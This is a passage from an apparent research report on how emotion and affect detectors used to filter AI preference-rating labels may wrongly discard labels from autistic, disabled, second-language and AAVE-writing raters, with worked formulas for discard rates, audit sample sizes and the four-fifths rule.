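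This is mildly reassuring, but it compares the same people in two languages. It does not show whether the detector is wrong more often for Danes speaking English than for native speakers, a difference that would cause second-language raters' labels to be discarded. The participants were also acting, and the sentence was easy. The researchers had dropped sentences containing "unfortunately" and "available" after some participants in a pilot had trouble pronouncing those words. Raters explaining why one answer is better than another will need many difficult words, and their hesitation or effort might sound like stress.

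Searches found no test of these detectors on second-language text. Writers who know fewer polite phrases may come across as blunt, and a detector could mistake bluntness for irritation. It could also miss real irritation if they complain in unusual ways. A vendor could test for errors by adapting the method of the Los Angeles audit. The vendor would take a few hundred written reasons from second-language raters, ask people with the same first language which ones sound angry, and compare the detector's false positive rate on these reasons with its rate on reasons from native speakers.

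## Checking detectors on autistic, other neurodivergent and disabled raters

Some people's brains, nerves or muscles work in ways that make their faces and voices differ from the patterns a detector has learned. An autistic rater may look bored while enjoying the task, and a rater whose face is paralysed on one side may look contemptuous while smiling.

Most of the research is clinical and aims to diagnose or treat people, so it rarely reports how often a detector mistakes calm patients for angry ones. Much of it also tests human observers rather than software. Those studies are relevant because detectors learn from people's labels, but they don't measure detectors' errors.

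### Autistic people's faces

The review *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* describes a meta-analysis comparing autistic and non-autistic people's expressions. Autistic people made spontaneous expressions less often and for less time. Their expressions were no less intense, but they were less accurate, meaning less like the ones other people expect. Across 67 comparisons, the average difference was about half a standard deviation. It was larger when researchers drew out expressions covertly than when they asked for them, which matters because raters at work are not posing.

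A flatness filter would therefore probably discard autistic raters' labels more often, but it would not affect every autistic rater. If expressiveness follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the autistic average is half a standard deviation lower, nearly a third of autistic people are still more expressive than the non-autistic average.

An anger filter might do the opposite. In *Mismatching Expressions*, Keating, Sowden-Carvalho and colleagues (2026) recorded 25 autistic and 26 non-autistic adults posing anger, happiness and sadness, silently and while saying a sentence. A phone's depth camera tracked their facial movements, and the researchers transferred these to one standard computer-generated face so that differences in face shape would not affect the comparison. When posing anger, the autistic participants lowered their eyebrows less and relied more on their mouths.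 Their smiles were smaller and involved the eyes less.

A detector that looks for lowered brows would miss some of this anger, so an anger filter might keep more of these raters' labels than it should. This is an inference, since Keating and colleagues did not run an emotion detector on the recordings, and spontaneous anger may look different from the anger they recorded.

These differences remained after the researchers accounted for alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings, which is common among autistic people. On a scale from 20 to 100, the autistic participants averaged 62 for alexithymia and the others 43. Alexithymia was linked to other differences. People with higher scores smiled more when posing anger while speaking, and turned down the corners of their mouths more when posing happiness. Alexithymia, rather than autism, was associated with how hard it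 was to tell a person's angry and happy expressions apart.

Trevisan, Bowering and Birmingham (2016), in *Alexithymia, but not autism spectrum disorder, may be related to the production*, found something similar when they used software to measure children's facial expressions during emotional videos. How much the children expressed was associated with their alexithymic traits but not their autistic traits. The 17 autistic children differed from the 17 non-autistic children only in how neutral their faces were.

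If alexithymia reduces expression more than autism does, comparing autistic raters with everyone else could hide the people a filter harms most, because autistic people without alexithymia would dilute the average. The comparison would also overlook non-autistic people with alexithymia, who would lose labels too. *Identifying and describing subtypes of spontaneous empathic facial expression production* (Quinde-Zlibut, Munshi and colleagues, 2022) took a more promising approach, using automated facial coding to look for different profiles of expressiveness among autistic adults instead of treating them as one group.

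### Emotion detectors on autistic children

Searches found no audit of emotion detectors on autistic adults. The closest study, *The Performance of Emotion Classifiers for Children With Parent-Reported Autism* (Kalantarian, Jedoui and colleagues, 2020), tested them on children. Twenty-one autistic children, aged about seven on average, acted out emotions in a charades game for a parent who held up a phone. Two people labelled still frames from videos of the game. The researchers kept 2,602 frames on which both agreed and ran them through commercial detectors from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Sighthound.

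The detectors recognised 63% to 82% of the happy frames, but the best of them found only 6 of the 51 angry ones, and Microsoft's and Amazon's found 3 each. An anger filter that used these detectors would keep nearly everything these children did while angry.

The results for neutral frames are more relevant to wrongly discarded labels. Amazon's detector recognised 49% of these frames as neutral, Microsoft's 53% and Sighthound's 65%. Google's had no neutral category. In one neutral frame, one detector found confusion, another disgust and a third happiness, while the fourth gave no answer. The remaining 35% to 51% includes frames that a detector took for emotions other than anger and frames in which no emotion reached the 70% confidence that the researchers required, so it is not a false positive rate for anger.

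The study also lacked a comparison group of non-autistic children. Kalantarian and colleagues point out that the datasets used to train such detectors contain few children, autistic or not, so the poor results may be due as much to age as to autism.

### How well people read autistic faces and voices

Autistic and non-autistic people have trouble recognising each other's facial expressions, according to a review by Keating and Cook, *Facial expression production and recognition in autism spectrum disorders*. This undermines the idea that autistic people simply express emotion badly. It also suggests how detectors might acquire their errors, since most annotators who label training faces are presumably not autistic.

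The difficulty varies by emotion. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), 81 people from the general population watched videos of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators describing emotional events in their lives. Viewers continuously rated how strongly the narrator felt, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. For happiness, the average correlation was 0.78 for autistic narrators and 0.87 for non-autistic narrators. For sadness, it was 0.86 and 0.91. For anger, there was no significant difference. With only two autistic narrators, the study cannot represent autistic people in general.

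Autistic people's reactions can be harder to read even when they are no less expressive. Cheang and colleagues describe earlier research in which observers watched silent videos of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four situations, such as hearing a joke or receiving compliments. Observers found the autistic people as expressive as the non-autistic people in three of the four situations, but had more trouble working out which situation the autistic people were in.

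People with the same diagnosis can differ in how well others recognise emotion in their voices. In *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues*, Gibson, Schmidt-Kassow and Paulmann (2023) had six autistic and six non-autistic speakers say neutral sentences, such as "The fence was painted brown", in different emotional tones. Fifty-three listeners then chose the emotion they heard. They recognised every emotion less well in the autistic men than in the non-autistic men. Among the women, the only significant difference was for fear.

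Gibson and colleagues think masking may explain this. Some autistic people, particularly women diagnosed late, mask by suppressing behaviour that others find odd or imitating how non-autistic people express themselves. A rater who masks well might pass an affect filter, but masking takes effort that could otherwise go into comparing answers. The evidence for a sex difference is weak because the study had only three autistic women and two non-autistic women, and the autistic women were at least 12 years older.

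The recordings also differed in features that voice detectors use. The autistic speakers had a higher average pitch, varied their loudness less, and took 2.8 seconds per sentence, compared with 2.3 for the other group. Some of the difference in pitch is probably because women made up half of the autistic group and only a third of the other. A detector might classify the high pitch as agitation and the slow, even delivery as boredom. Searches found no test of a voice emotion detector on autistic adults. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites work warning that diagnostic voice software may classify autistic speech as "monotonous", and a flatness filter would act on the same sort of judgement.

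### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, a symptom called hypomimia, so a rater with the condition may look uninterested in everything. The review *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that up to 92% of patients have hypomimia. It is less common early in the disease. In *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease*, human assessors found it in 45% of newly diagnosed patients, and software that analysed videos of the patients talking found it in 57%. The software distinguished patients from healthy people with 78% accuracy.

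That software measures movement rather than classifying emotions, but if it can identify many people with Parkinson's by how little their faces move, a flatness filter, which discards labels from unmoving faces, will discard many of their labels too. Searches found no audit that measured how often this happens.

Human observers also misread the faces of people with Parkinson's or Alzheimer's disease. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, people who scored normally on a standard emotion-recognition test read emotions less accurately from the faces of either patient group than from those of healthy people.

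Some affected raters would not know why the filter kept flagging them. *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia* notes that, in people with a certain sleep disorder, reduced facial expression (hypomimia) can appear up to ten years before doctors diagnose Parkinson's. Exempting raters who declare a disability would not help these people. Telling them to look more engaged would not help much either, because hypomimia affects deliberate expressions as well as spontaneous ones.

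### Facial palsy and stroke

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis caused by damage to the nerve that moves the face, usually on one side. About 20% to 30% of patients never fully recover, and their face also moves involuntarily when they move it on purpose, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis*. People who talk to them often see negative emotion in their faces even when the patients are smiling.

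Software can make the same mistake. When surgeons ran an emotion detector on the deliberate smiles of 10 people without palsy, it detected 100% joy and no negative emotion. For 30 patients with one-sided palsy, the median result was 15% joy and 60% negative emotion. After operations to restore their smiles, it was 84% joy and no negative emotion. So a filter for negative emotion could discard labels from someone who is visibly trying to smile. The test combined all negative emotions, so it does not show how often a filter for anger alone would discard these labels.

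The surgeons wanted a quick substitute for asking laypeople how a patient's face looks to them, so they did not regard the result as an error. Müller, Pfister and colleagues (2025) recommend emotion detectors for that purpose in *Artificial Intelligence in Facial Palsy Treatment*. Reproducing strangers' first impressions may make a detector useful to a surgeon, but it is a defect in an affect filter, which has to detect how the rater feels.

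Müller, Pfister and colleagues reviewed 35 studies that used face-analysis software on palsy patients. They treat only neutral and happy expressions as validated, and not anger, even for FaceReader, the commercial detector that did so well on Caucasian faces in the cross-race test.

Treatment may help a patient without changing the detector's scores. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) injected 11 patients with botulinum toxin to relax overactive muscles. Three weeks later, the patients' faces moved more symmetrically and they reported better social well-being, but none of FaceReader's scores for the seven emotions had changed significantly. This may be because relaxed muscles also move less, which gives the software less to detect. With 11 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate change.

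We found no test of emotion detectors on people with facial weakness after a stroke. Results from people with facial palsy may not apply to them, because facial palsy often affects the forehead, which a stroke usually spares. A stroke survivor might therefore frown normally but smile unevenly.

### Dementia and the first step of face analysis

Many face programs begin by locating landmarks such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyebrows. If they misplace these landmarks, any emotion score based on them will be unreliable. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven such programs on 688 frontal pictures of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in long-term care. The researchers marked the landmarks by hand and counted a program as successful when its average error was within 5% of the face's diagonal.

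The seven programs succeeded on 72% to 92% of the pictures of people without dementia, but on only 51% to 72% of the pictures of people with dementia. The gap ranged from about 8 to 22 percentage points and was statistically significant for every program. It was larger around the mouth, eyes and nose than around the jaw and brows.

Few people in long-term care with dementia will label data, though some older people with milder impairment use chatbots and may click on the better of two answers. The pictures also came from a physiotherapy examination to locate pain, so many of the faces showed pain. A neural network that scores the whole image without locating landmarks might not have this weakness. The study matters mainly because it tested software on a clinical group and used a matched task for comparison, which is rare.

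### Speech disorders

Dysarthria is slurred, slow or weak speech caused by poor muscle control, for example after a stroke or in Parkinson's disease. In *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023) recorded emotional speech from Chinese patients with dysarthria and from people without it. Software recognised the emotion from audio 78% of the time for people without dysarthria and 60% for patients. With signals recorded from the vocal folds instead of a microphone, accuracy fell to 51% and 38%.

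An 18-point gap in accuracy is a good reason not to trust a voice filter with these raters, but it does not show whether an anger filter would discard too many or too few of their labels. Zhu and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the disease affects how patients express emotion, so better recording equipment would probably not remove it.

Searches found no audit of emotion detectors on people who stammer. A detector that analyses pace and loudness could classify repeated sounds, long pauses and visible effort as stress. Stammering also varies from day to day and often gets worse under pressure. Some flags might correctly indicate stress, but the stress could come from having to speak to a machine rather than from anything that affects the rater's judgement. Letting the rater type would avoid the problem.

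### Mentions of disability in text

A text detector can penalise a rater for naming a disability. In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, Venkit and Wilson (2021) built a set of 1,126 test sentences to check whether software scores text lower for mentioning disability when an unbiased reader would find the mention neutral. They found statistically significant bias in all four sentiment tools they tested (TextBlob, VADER, Google's cloud service and DistilBERT) and in two models for detecting toxic comments. A later version of the work, *Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023), also examined Twitter and Reddit conversations about disability and confirmed the bias in the same sentiment tools and in two versions of Toxic-BERT.

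Suppose a user chooses between two answers and writes, "I'm blind, and answer B only makes sense if you can see the chart." The comment is calm and explains the choice. A biased tool might still score it as negative because of the word "blind", and a filter would then discard one of the few labels the developer could use to learn which answers work for blind people. The filter would also discard labels from sighted people who wrote about a blind relative, but not from disabled raters who never mentioned their disability.

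How often this would happen is unknown. The changes in scores were statistically significant, but they may have been too small to cross a filter's threshold. The tools are also old, and searches found no comparable test of the language models that a developer would probably use today. Running the 1,126 sentences through a current model would take very little time.

Some autistic people write more bluntly than others expect, and a detector could mistake this for hostility, as it might with people writing in a second language. We found no audit of sentiment or toxicity models on text by autistic writers.

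### Self-reports and bodily signals

A developer could avoid analyzing faces, voices and text by asking raters how they feel, as Mortágua's simulated system did with a mood score from 1 to 10. This would remove the detector's errors, but people with alexithymia may be unable to answer accurately. A rater who cannot tell anger from tiredness might report a low mood on an ordinary day, or report nothing on a very bad one.

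Alexithymia also makes detectors harder to audit. An auditor needs to know how each rater felt, and the obvious way to find out is to ask the rater. But when a rater with alexithymia reports a different feeling from the one detected, it is unclear which is wrong. Other people's judgements are not a safe substitute if those people misread the same faces as the detector. In the Los Angeles audit of tweets, speakers of AAVE decided which AAVE tweets were angry, but asking autistic people to judge autistic faces might not work. Cheang and colleagues cite a study in which autistic observers were as poor as non-autistic ones at recognising autistic people's expressions in photographs.

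A vendor could avoid this problem by recording raters while they compare answers on dull, harmless subjects, such as unit conversions. Few people will be angry about those, so nearly every anger flag would be false, regardless of what raters report. The vendor could then compare false-flag rates between groups directly.

Heart rate and skin conductance can be measured without reading raters' expressions or asking them to name their feelings, which makes these measures attractive for raters whose faces a camera misreads. But health and medication can affect the readings. Beta blockers slow the heart and could hide stress, while stimulants prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can raise the heart rate and create a false sign of stress. An irregular heartbeat can distort measures based on the time between beats. Comparing raters with their own usual readings would help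 if they take a steady dose, but less if the drug wears off during a shift. Searches found no audit that measured how often these drugs or an irregular heartbeat cause false flags.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* cites a warning that hiring software may mistake an autistic candidate's lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. A filter that treats looking away from the screen as inattention could similarly misjudge autistic raters. Searches found no study that measured this error in raters, and none that tested emotion or attention detectors on adults with ADHD.

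### Raters whom a detector cannot score

Sometimes the detector also produces no score at all, because the rater's face is out of view, a hand covers the mouth, or the rater does not speak. The developer then has to decide what happens to the label. A cautious developer might keep a label only if the detector has classified the rater as calm. This rule discards every label without a score, even though the detector never classified those raters as angry.

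The effect can be larger than that of false flags. If m is the share of a rater's labels with no reading and f is the share of the remaining labels that the detector flags, the rater loses

m + (1 − m) × f.

A rater with 5% of readings missing and 10% of the rest flagged would lose 14.5% of their labels. A rater with 40% missing and only 5% of the rest flagged would lose 43%. An auditor who looked only at flags would conclude that the filter treats the second rater better.

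In the charades study, at least one human labeller marked 2,123 of the 5,418 frames, or 39%, as unusable. Usually the picture was blurred or the child had left the frame, often because the parent had just tilted the phone. A webcam on a desk would lose far fewer frames. The study had no non-autistic children for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether autism contributed. *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism*, a review, found that researchers reported disturbances with every kind of signal, including faces, speech and bodily measures, and that a reading may be "temporarily or permanently unavailable".

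A detector could fail to get a reading from an adult for many reasons. A blind rater may not face the camera, a rater with a tremor may blur the picture, and someone who communicates through a speech device has no natural voice to score. The facial landmark programs that Asgarian and colleagues tested did much worse on faces in profile. The four they ran on side views succeeded on only 35% to 45% of pictures of people without dementia and 22% to 37% of pictures of people with it.

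Published error rates usually leave these cases out. Kalantarian and colleagues calculated accuracy only on usable frames, and the dementia study included only the 86 of its original 102 participants whose pictures were good enough. This is a reasonable way to test a detector, but it excludes from the audits the people most likely to lose labels through missing readings.

If a program records a missing reading as zero, an anger filter will keep the label and a flatness filter will discard it. Developers should record missing readings separately from zeros and report how common they are in each group before choosing a default for handling them.

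### Adapting a detector to a clinical group

Training a detector on the people it misreads can make it much more accurate for them. In *A novel facial emotion recognition method for stress inference*, Xu and colleagues collected pictures of 45 patients with facial paralysis making six basic expressions. A model trained only on healthy faces recognised 23.9% of the patients' expressions, not much better than the 17% expected from guessing if all six were equally common. A model trained only on the patients recognised about 47%, and one trained first on healthy faces and then on the patients recognised 66.6%.

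That is a large improvement with data from only 45 people, but the adapted model still got a third of the expressions wrong. It was also less accurate for patients with more severe paralysis. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports accuracies of 72% for mild, 66% for moderate and 62% for severe cases.

Results for dementia were more mixed. Asgarian and colleagues retrained or fine-tuned four of their landmark programs on pictures of older adults from the same study, and tested each program on people whose pictures had not been used to train it. The table shows how often each program succeeded on frontal faces.

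| Program | No dementia, before | Dementia, before | No dementia, after | Dementia, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN | 81.5% | 61.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% |
| AAM | 87.8% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| CLNF | 71.9% | 63.4% | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| CFSS | 80.1% | 65.8% | 56.5% | 36.9% |

In Asgarian and colleagues' results, the gap between the two groups shrank after retraining from about 20 points to 6 for FAN and from 16 to 10 for AAM, although they conclude that retraining cannot reduce it. The gap grew for the other two. CFSS became much worse for everyone, possibly because the new training set was too small for it.

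Fine-tuning lowered FAN's failure rate from 38% to 10% on pictures of people with dementia, and from 18% to 4% on pictures of others. Far fewer people would lose labels, but those with dementia would still lose them more than twice as often as the others.

A vendor that adapted a detector this way would also have to decide which raters to use it on. Using the palsy model only for raters with palsy means asking raters about their health, and some will prefer not to answer. The vendor could avoid asking by using the model for everyone, but would first need to check that it had not become less accurate on other faces.

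## Calculating which groups' labels are discarded

A developer who knows a detector's error rates can't yet say how many labels each group will lose, because that also depends on how often people in the group are really angry. An anger filter discards some labels from angry raters, whom it targets, and some from calm raters, whom the detector misreads. For any group,

discard rate = (share truly in the target state × sensitivity) + (share not in it × false positive rate).

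### A worked example

The clearest measured false positive rates for two groups are SpanEmo's 25% for General American English (GAE) and 60% for AAVE, from the audit of tweets by Dorn and colleagues. Suppose a developer uses SpanEmo on raters' written comments, 10% of the labels in each group come from angry raters, and the detector flags 80% of those. The discard rates are

- GAE: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.25) = 30.5%
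- AAVE: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.60) = 62%

The filter keeps 69.5% of the GAE labels and 38% of the AAVE labels, so AAVE labels are 0.55 times as likely to be kept as GAE labels (the retention ratio). Of every 62 AAVE labels discarded, 54 come from calm raters and are discarded by mistake.

If a group supplies a share q of all labels before filtering and its retention ratio is R, its share afterwards is

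q × R / (q × R + 1 − q).

With q = 12% and R = 0.55, the group's share falls to 6.9%. This matters for the trained model if the group's preferences differ from everyone else's.

### Which inputs matter

The two false positive rates in this example were measured on tweets. The 10%, 80% and 12% are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Inputs | GAE discarded | AAVE discarded | Retention ratio | Share of a group that supplied 12% |
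|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30.5% | 62.0% | 0.55 | 6.9% |
| Nobody angry | 25.0% | 60.0% | 0.53 | 6.8% |
| 30% angry in both groups | 41.5% | 66.0% | 0.58 | 7.3% |
| Sensitivity 50% | 27.5% | 59.0% | 0.57 | 7.2% |
| Sensitivity 91% | 31.6% | 63.1% | 0.54 | 6.9% |
| 12% of GAE and 47% of AAVE angry, sensitivity 91% | 32.9% | 74.6% | 0.38 | 4.9% |
| False positive rates 7% and 21% | 14.3% | 26.9% | 0.85 | 10.4% |

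If the two groups are equally angry, the assumptions hardly affect the retention ratio. When few raters are angry, nearly all the discarded labels are false positives, so the ratio is close to 0.40 / 0.75, where the two numbers are the shares of calm labels that are kept in each group.

The 91% is SpanEmo's actual sensitivity to anger across the whole sample of tweets. It is high partly because the audit used a very low cut-off.

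Differences in how often each group is angry matter more. Of the tweets SpanEmo labelled angry, 49% actually were. Given its sensitivity and its overall false positive rate of 37%, about 28% of the sample must have been angry. The same figures imply that roughly 12% of the GAE tweets and 47% of the AAVE-dense ones were angry, though rounding makes this split uncertain. Raters comparing chatbot answers are presumably calmer than people on Twitter, so I would not apply these rates to labelling. But they do show that a developer can't assume groups are angry equally often.

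The last row uses GPT-4o-mini's approximate false positive rates from the same audit. With that detector, the group would keep most of its share.

The estimates also have sampling error, because the sample contained only about 215 calm AAVE-dense tweets and 410 calm GAE ones, by the same rough calculation. That puts the false positive rate at about 53% to 67% for the AAVE-dense tweets and 21% to 29% for the GAE ones, and the retention ratio in the main example at about 0.46 to 0.64.

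These figures describe labels with comments in AAVE, which is not the same as labels from African American raters. If half of those raters' comments were in AAVE and half in GAE, the filter would discard 46% of their labels and the retention ratio would be 0.77.

### Unequal losses from an equally accurate detector

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for everyone. In a reserved group, 10% of raters show anger while labelling. In an expressive group, 30% do. The discard rates are then

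- reserved group: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.10) = 17%
- expressive group: (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.10) = 31%

The retention ratio is 0.83, even though an audit of the detector would find no bias. The target state is visible anger, so the reserved raters may keep more labels simply because they hide their anger.

Making the detector more accurate would widen this gap. A perfect detector would discard exactly 10% and 30%, for a ratio of 0.78.

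Equal discard rates can hide different error rates. If nobody in one group is angry and the detector has a 20% false positive rate for that group, it discards 20% of the group's labels, all in error. If 20% of another group are angry, and the detector has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate for them, it also discards 20% of their labels, but only a fifth of those discards are errors.

A developer therefore needs another measure besides the retention ratio. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the equal opportunity difference, which compares how often people who deserve a favourable outcome get it across groups. For an anger filter, this is the difference between groups in the share of calm labels kept. It is 40% minus 75%, or −35 percentage points, in the SpanEmo example and zero for the equally accurate detector.

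### Dropping whole raters

A filter that removes raters instead of single labels can turn a moderate gap between groups into a much larger one. If each label is flagged independently at the discard rates from the SpanEmo example, removing every rater with flags on at least 5 of 10 labels removes about 16% of the GAE raters and 87% of the AAVE raters. The retention ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.16, and a group that supplied 12% of the original labels supplies about 2% of those that remain.

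The disparity grows when raters are judged on more labels. A rule that removes raters flagged on at least half of 100 labels removes almost none of the GAE raters and over 99% of the AAVE raters, because a larger sample places nearly everyone on the side of the cut-off where their group's average lies. Waiting for more evidence, which developers usually consider cautious, here only makes the filter more certain to act on the detector's bias.

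Flags will not be fully independent in practice, because the detector nearly always misclassifies some people's writing and rarely flags others in the same group. If each rater gets a flag on every label or on none, the rule removes 30.5% and 62% of raters, the same percentages as filtering single labels. The true figures would probably lie between this extreme and full independence. That is still a good reason to look at individual labels first, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a qualitative review before excluding any annotator, even for inconsistent answers.

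### Running the filter without acting on it

Nobody has measured the formula's inputs for preference raters, but a developer could measure them with a dry run. The filter would score labels during a few weeks of ordinary work, and the developer would record which ones it flagged for removal but keep them all in the dataset.

The record should include the detector's raw score, so that the developer can try other thresholds later, and should mark labels without a score. It should also include the rater, the session and the type of task. Without the type of task, differences in workload can look like differences between groups. Suppose the filter flags 30% of labels on distressing prompts and 10% on neutral ones, whoever the rater is. A team that spends 80% of its time on distressing prompts will have a discard rate of 26%, and a team that spends 20% will have a rate of 14%. To separate workload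 differences from group differences, the developer could give all groups a shared set of prompts in random order.

A developer can calculate the discard rates and the retention ratio from the flags alone. To find out how many flags are wrong, members of each group should re-judge a sample of their own group's labels without seeing the detector's verdict. Having two judges per item would let the developer check how well they agree. In the tweet audit, AAVE speakers agreed with each other about anger quite well, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for the other annotators (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For autistic raters, whose expressions other autistic people may also misread, a trial on dull and harmless topics is a better test.

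The sample has to include labels that the detector did not flag, and the developer has to weight the results. Suppose the detector flags 200 of a group's 1,000 labels. Judges look at 100 flagged labels and find 30 angry, then look at 100 unflagged labels and find 2 angry. Scaled up to all 1,000 labels, that would be about 60 angry and 140 calm among the flagged labels, and 16 angry and 784 calm among the rest.

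- False positive rate: 140 / (140 + 784) = 15%
- Sensitivity: 60 / (60 + 16) = 79%

Without the weighting, the calculated false positive rate would be 70 / 168, or 42%, which is badly wrong. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends on only two unflagged labels. It would have been 88% with one such label and 71% with three.

The developer should then repeat the calculation at several thresholds, because different measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose calm messages' anger scores follow bell curves of equal width in both dialects, and the current threshold gives false positive rates of 25% and 60%. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation lowers the rates to about 5% and 23%. If nobody is angry, the retention ratio improves from 0.53 to 0.81, while the ratio between the two false positive rates doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. Reporting only one of these ratios can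 therefore make the change look like an improvement or a deterioration. A higher threshold also misses more of the angry raters the filter is meant to catch. If the developer picks a threshold because the gap looks small there, they should check that the gap is also small on fresh labels.

The same calculation is worth doing for existing quality filters, since an affect filter might be no worse than what the developer already uses. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether race, sex, age, education, politics and other traits predicted how erratically 97 people rated harmful prompts, and found that these traits explained almost none of the variation. This suggests that a consistency filter would discard labels more evenly across groups than an affect filter. But the estimate for Black raters has a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.11 on a scale where the typical spread between raters is 0.09,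 so the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

Checking one characteristic at a time can also hide a gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and the filter discards 30%, 10%, 10% and 30% of their labels, respectively. It then discards 20% of labels from Black raters, White raters, women and men alike, so an audit that checked race and sex separately would find no gap.

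### How many raters the audit needs

Suppose a developer wants to be able to detect a difference between discard rates of 10% and 15%. With the usual allowance of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent labels needed from each group is

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This comes to 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 683.

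Labels from the same rater are not independent, however, so the developer must apply the Kish design effect again, this time grouping labels by rater instead of by team. If each rater gives 20 labels and the intraclass correlation of their flags is 0.2, the developer must multiply 683 by 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, which gives about 3,280 labels from 164 raters in each group. If each rater gives 100 labels, the audit needs about 14,200 labels from 142 raters in each group. At this correlation, the audit needs at least about 137 raters per group, no matter how many labels each one gives.

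A large vendor could do this for the main ethnic groups but not for every combination of traits. In a workforce of 5,000 where 12% of raters are Black and 2% are autistic, only about 12 people would be both if the two traits are unrelated. The developer could recruit more such raters for the audit or combine several months of data from different people. Otherwise, the estimate will have a wide confidence interval, and a finding of "no significant difference" among 12 people would be very weak evidence that the discard rates are equal.

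Confidence intervals for the retention ratio should also account for labels being grouped by rater. A simple method is to draw raters at random with replacement, keep all the labels from each rater drawn, and recalculate the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

### The four-fifths rule as a benchmark

Chance alone will make most retention ratios differ from 1, so an auditor needs a threshold for what counts as too low. One possible threshold comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines (EEOC, 2024), under which federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer whose hiring test has an adverse impact is expected to show that the test is valid for the job.

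Algorithm auditors have adopted this threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, for example, counts a ratio below 0.80 as a failure. If the selection rate is the share of labels kept, SpanEmo fails with a ratio of 0.55 and GPT-4o-mini passes with 0.85.

The ratio of two groups' survival rates barely reflects differences in their discard rates when most labels survive. If a filter discards 1% of one group's labels and 20% of another's, the ratio is 0.81 and the filter passes, although the second group loses labels at twenty times the rate. The rule can also penalise accuracy, as in the example of the reserved and expressive groups, where the perfect detector fails with a ratio of 0.78 and the one that makes mistakes passes with 0.83.

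Small losses accumulate over several filters. Three filters with a ratio of 0.9 each would pass separately, but if they act independently, their combined ratio is 0.73. The guidelines call for checking the whole selection process first, and usually its components only if the whole process shows an adverse impact. A developer should check both, since a second filter with the opposite bias could hide the effect of the first.

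The guidelines treat 0.80 as a rule of thumb. Smaller differences may count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they rest on small numbers. If the filter keeps seven of a group's ten raters, compared with 90% of other raters, the ratio is 0.78. Keeping one more rater would make it 0.89. For cases like this, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

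*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) calls borrowing the rule "epistemic trespassing" and quotes the regulation at length to show how complex its legal scope is. The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group in employment decisions, and passing it does not make a filter lawful. It excludes employers' duties towards disabled people, so it provides no official benchmark for autistic raters or raters with Parkinson's disease.

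The rule may soon lose its official status. The Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines containing the rule, with final action projected for November 2026, though searches found no final rescission. Rescission would leave the statute that prohibits discrimination in force, and it would not make the 0.80 threshold any better or worse as arithmetic.

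Under the guidelines, when two procedures serve the purpose about equally well, an employer should use the one with the lesser adverse impact. This rule may be more useful to a developer than the 0.80 threshold. A developer who followed it would compare the affect filter with other ways of improving the labels instead of stopping once the ratio reached the threshold.

### Raters whose group is unknown

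All these calculations require each rater's group membership, which preference datasets rarely record. The obvious way to collect it is a voluntary survey, kept apart from pay and performance records, ideally by someone other than the vendor, because raters have good reason to be wary of telling an employer about a disability while that employer tests software that could discard their work.

US developers may also find less information in ordinary employment records. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the reports in which employers give it workforce figures. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, federal contractors had to stop using a standard disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026. Neither change prevents a developer from running its own voluntary survey for an audit.

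Guessing membership from names or addresses is a poor substitute, because wrong guesses mix the groups and make the gap look smaller. Suppose 80% of the labels a proxy assigns to AAVE and 5% of those it assigns to GAE are really in AAVE. The true retention ratio of 0.55 would then appear as 0.65. For a text filter, measuring dialect directly in the comments, as Dorn and colleagues did, makes more sense, because the detector scores the writing and needs no information about the writer's race.

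Undisclosed disabilities do little to hide a gap in discard rates when the raters who don't disclose are a small share of the comparison group. Suppose 10% of raters are autistic, half of them disclose it, and the filter discards 40% of autistic raters' labels and 15% of everyone else's. Including the undisclosed autistic raters in the comparison group raises its discard rate only from 15% to 16.3%, which is still far below 40%.

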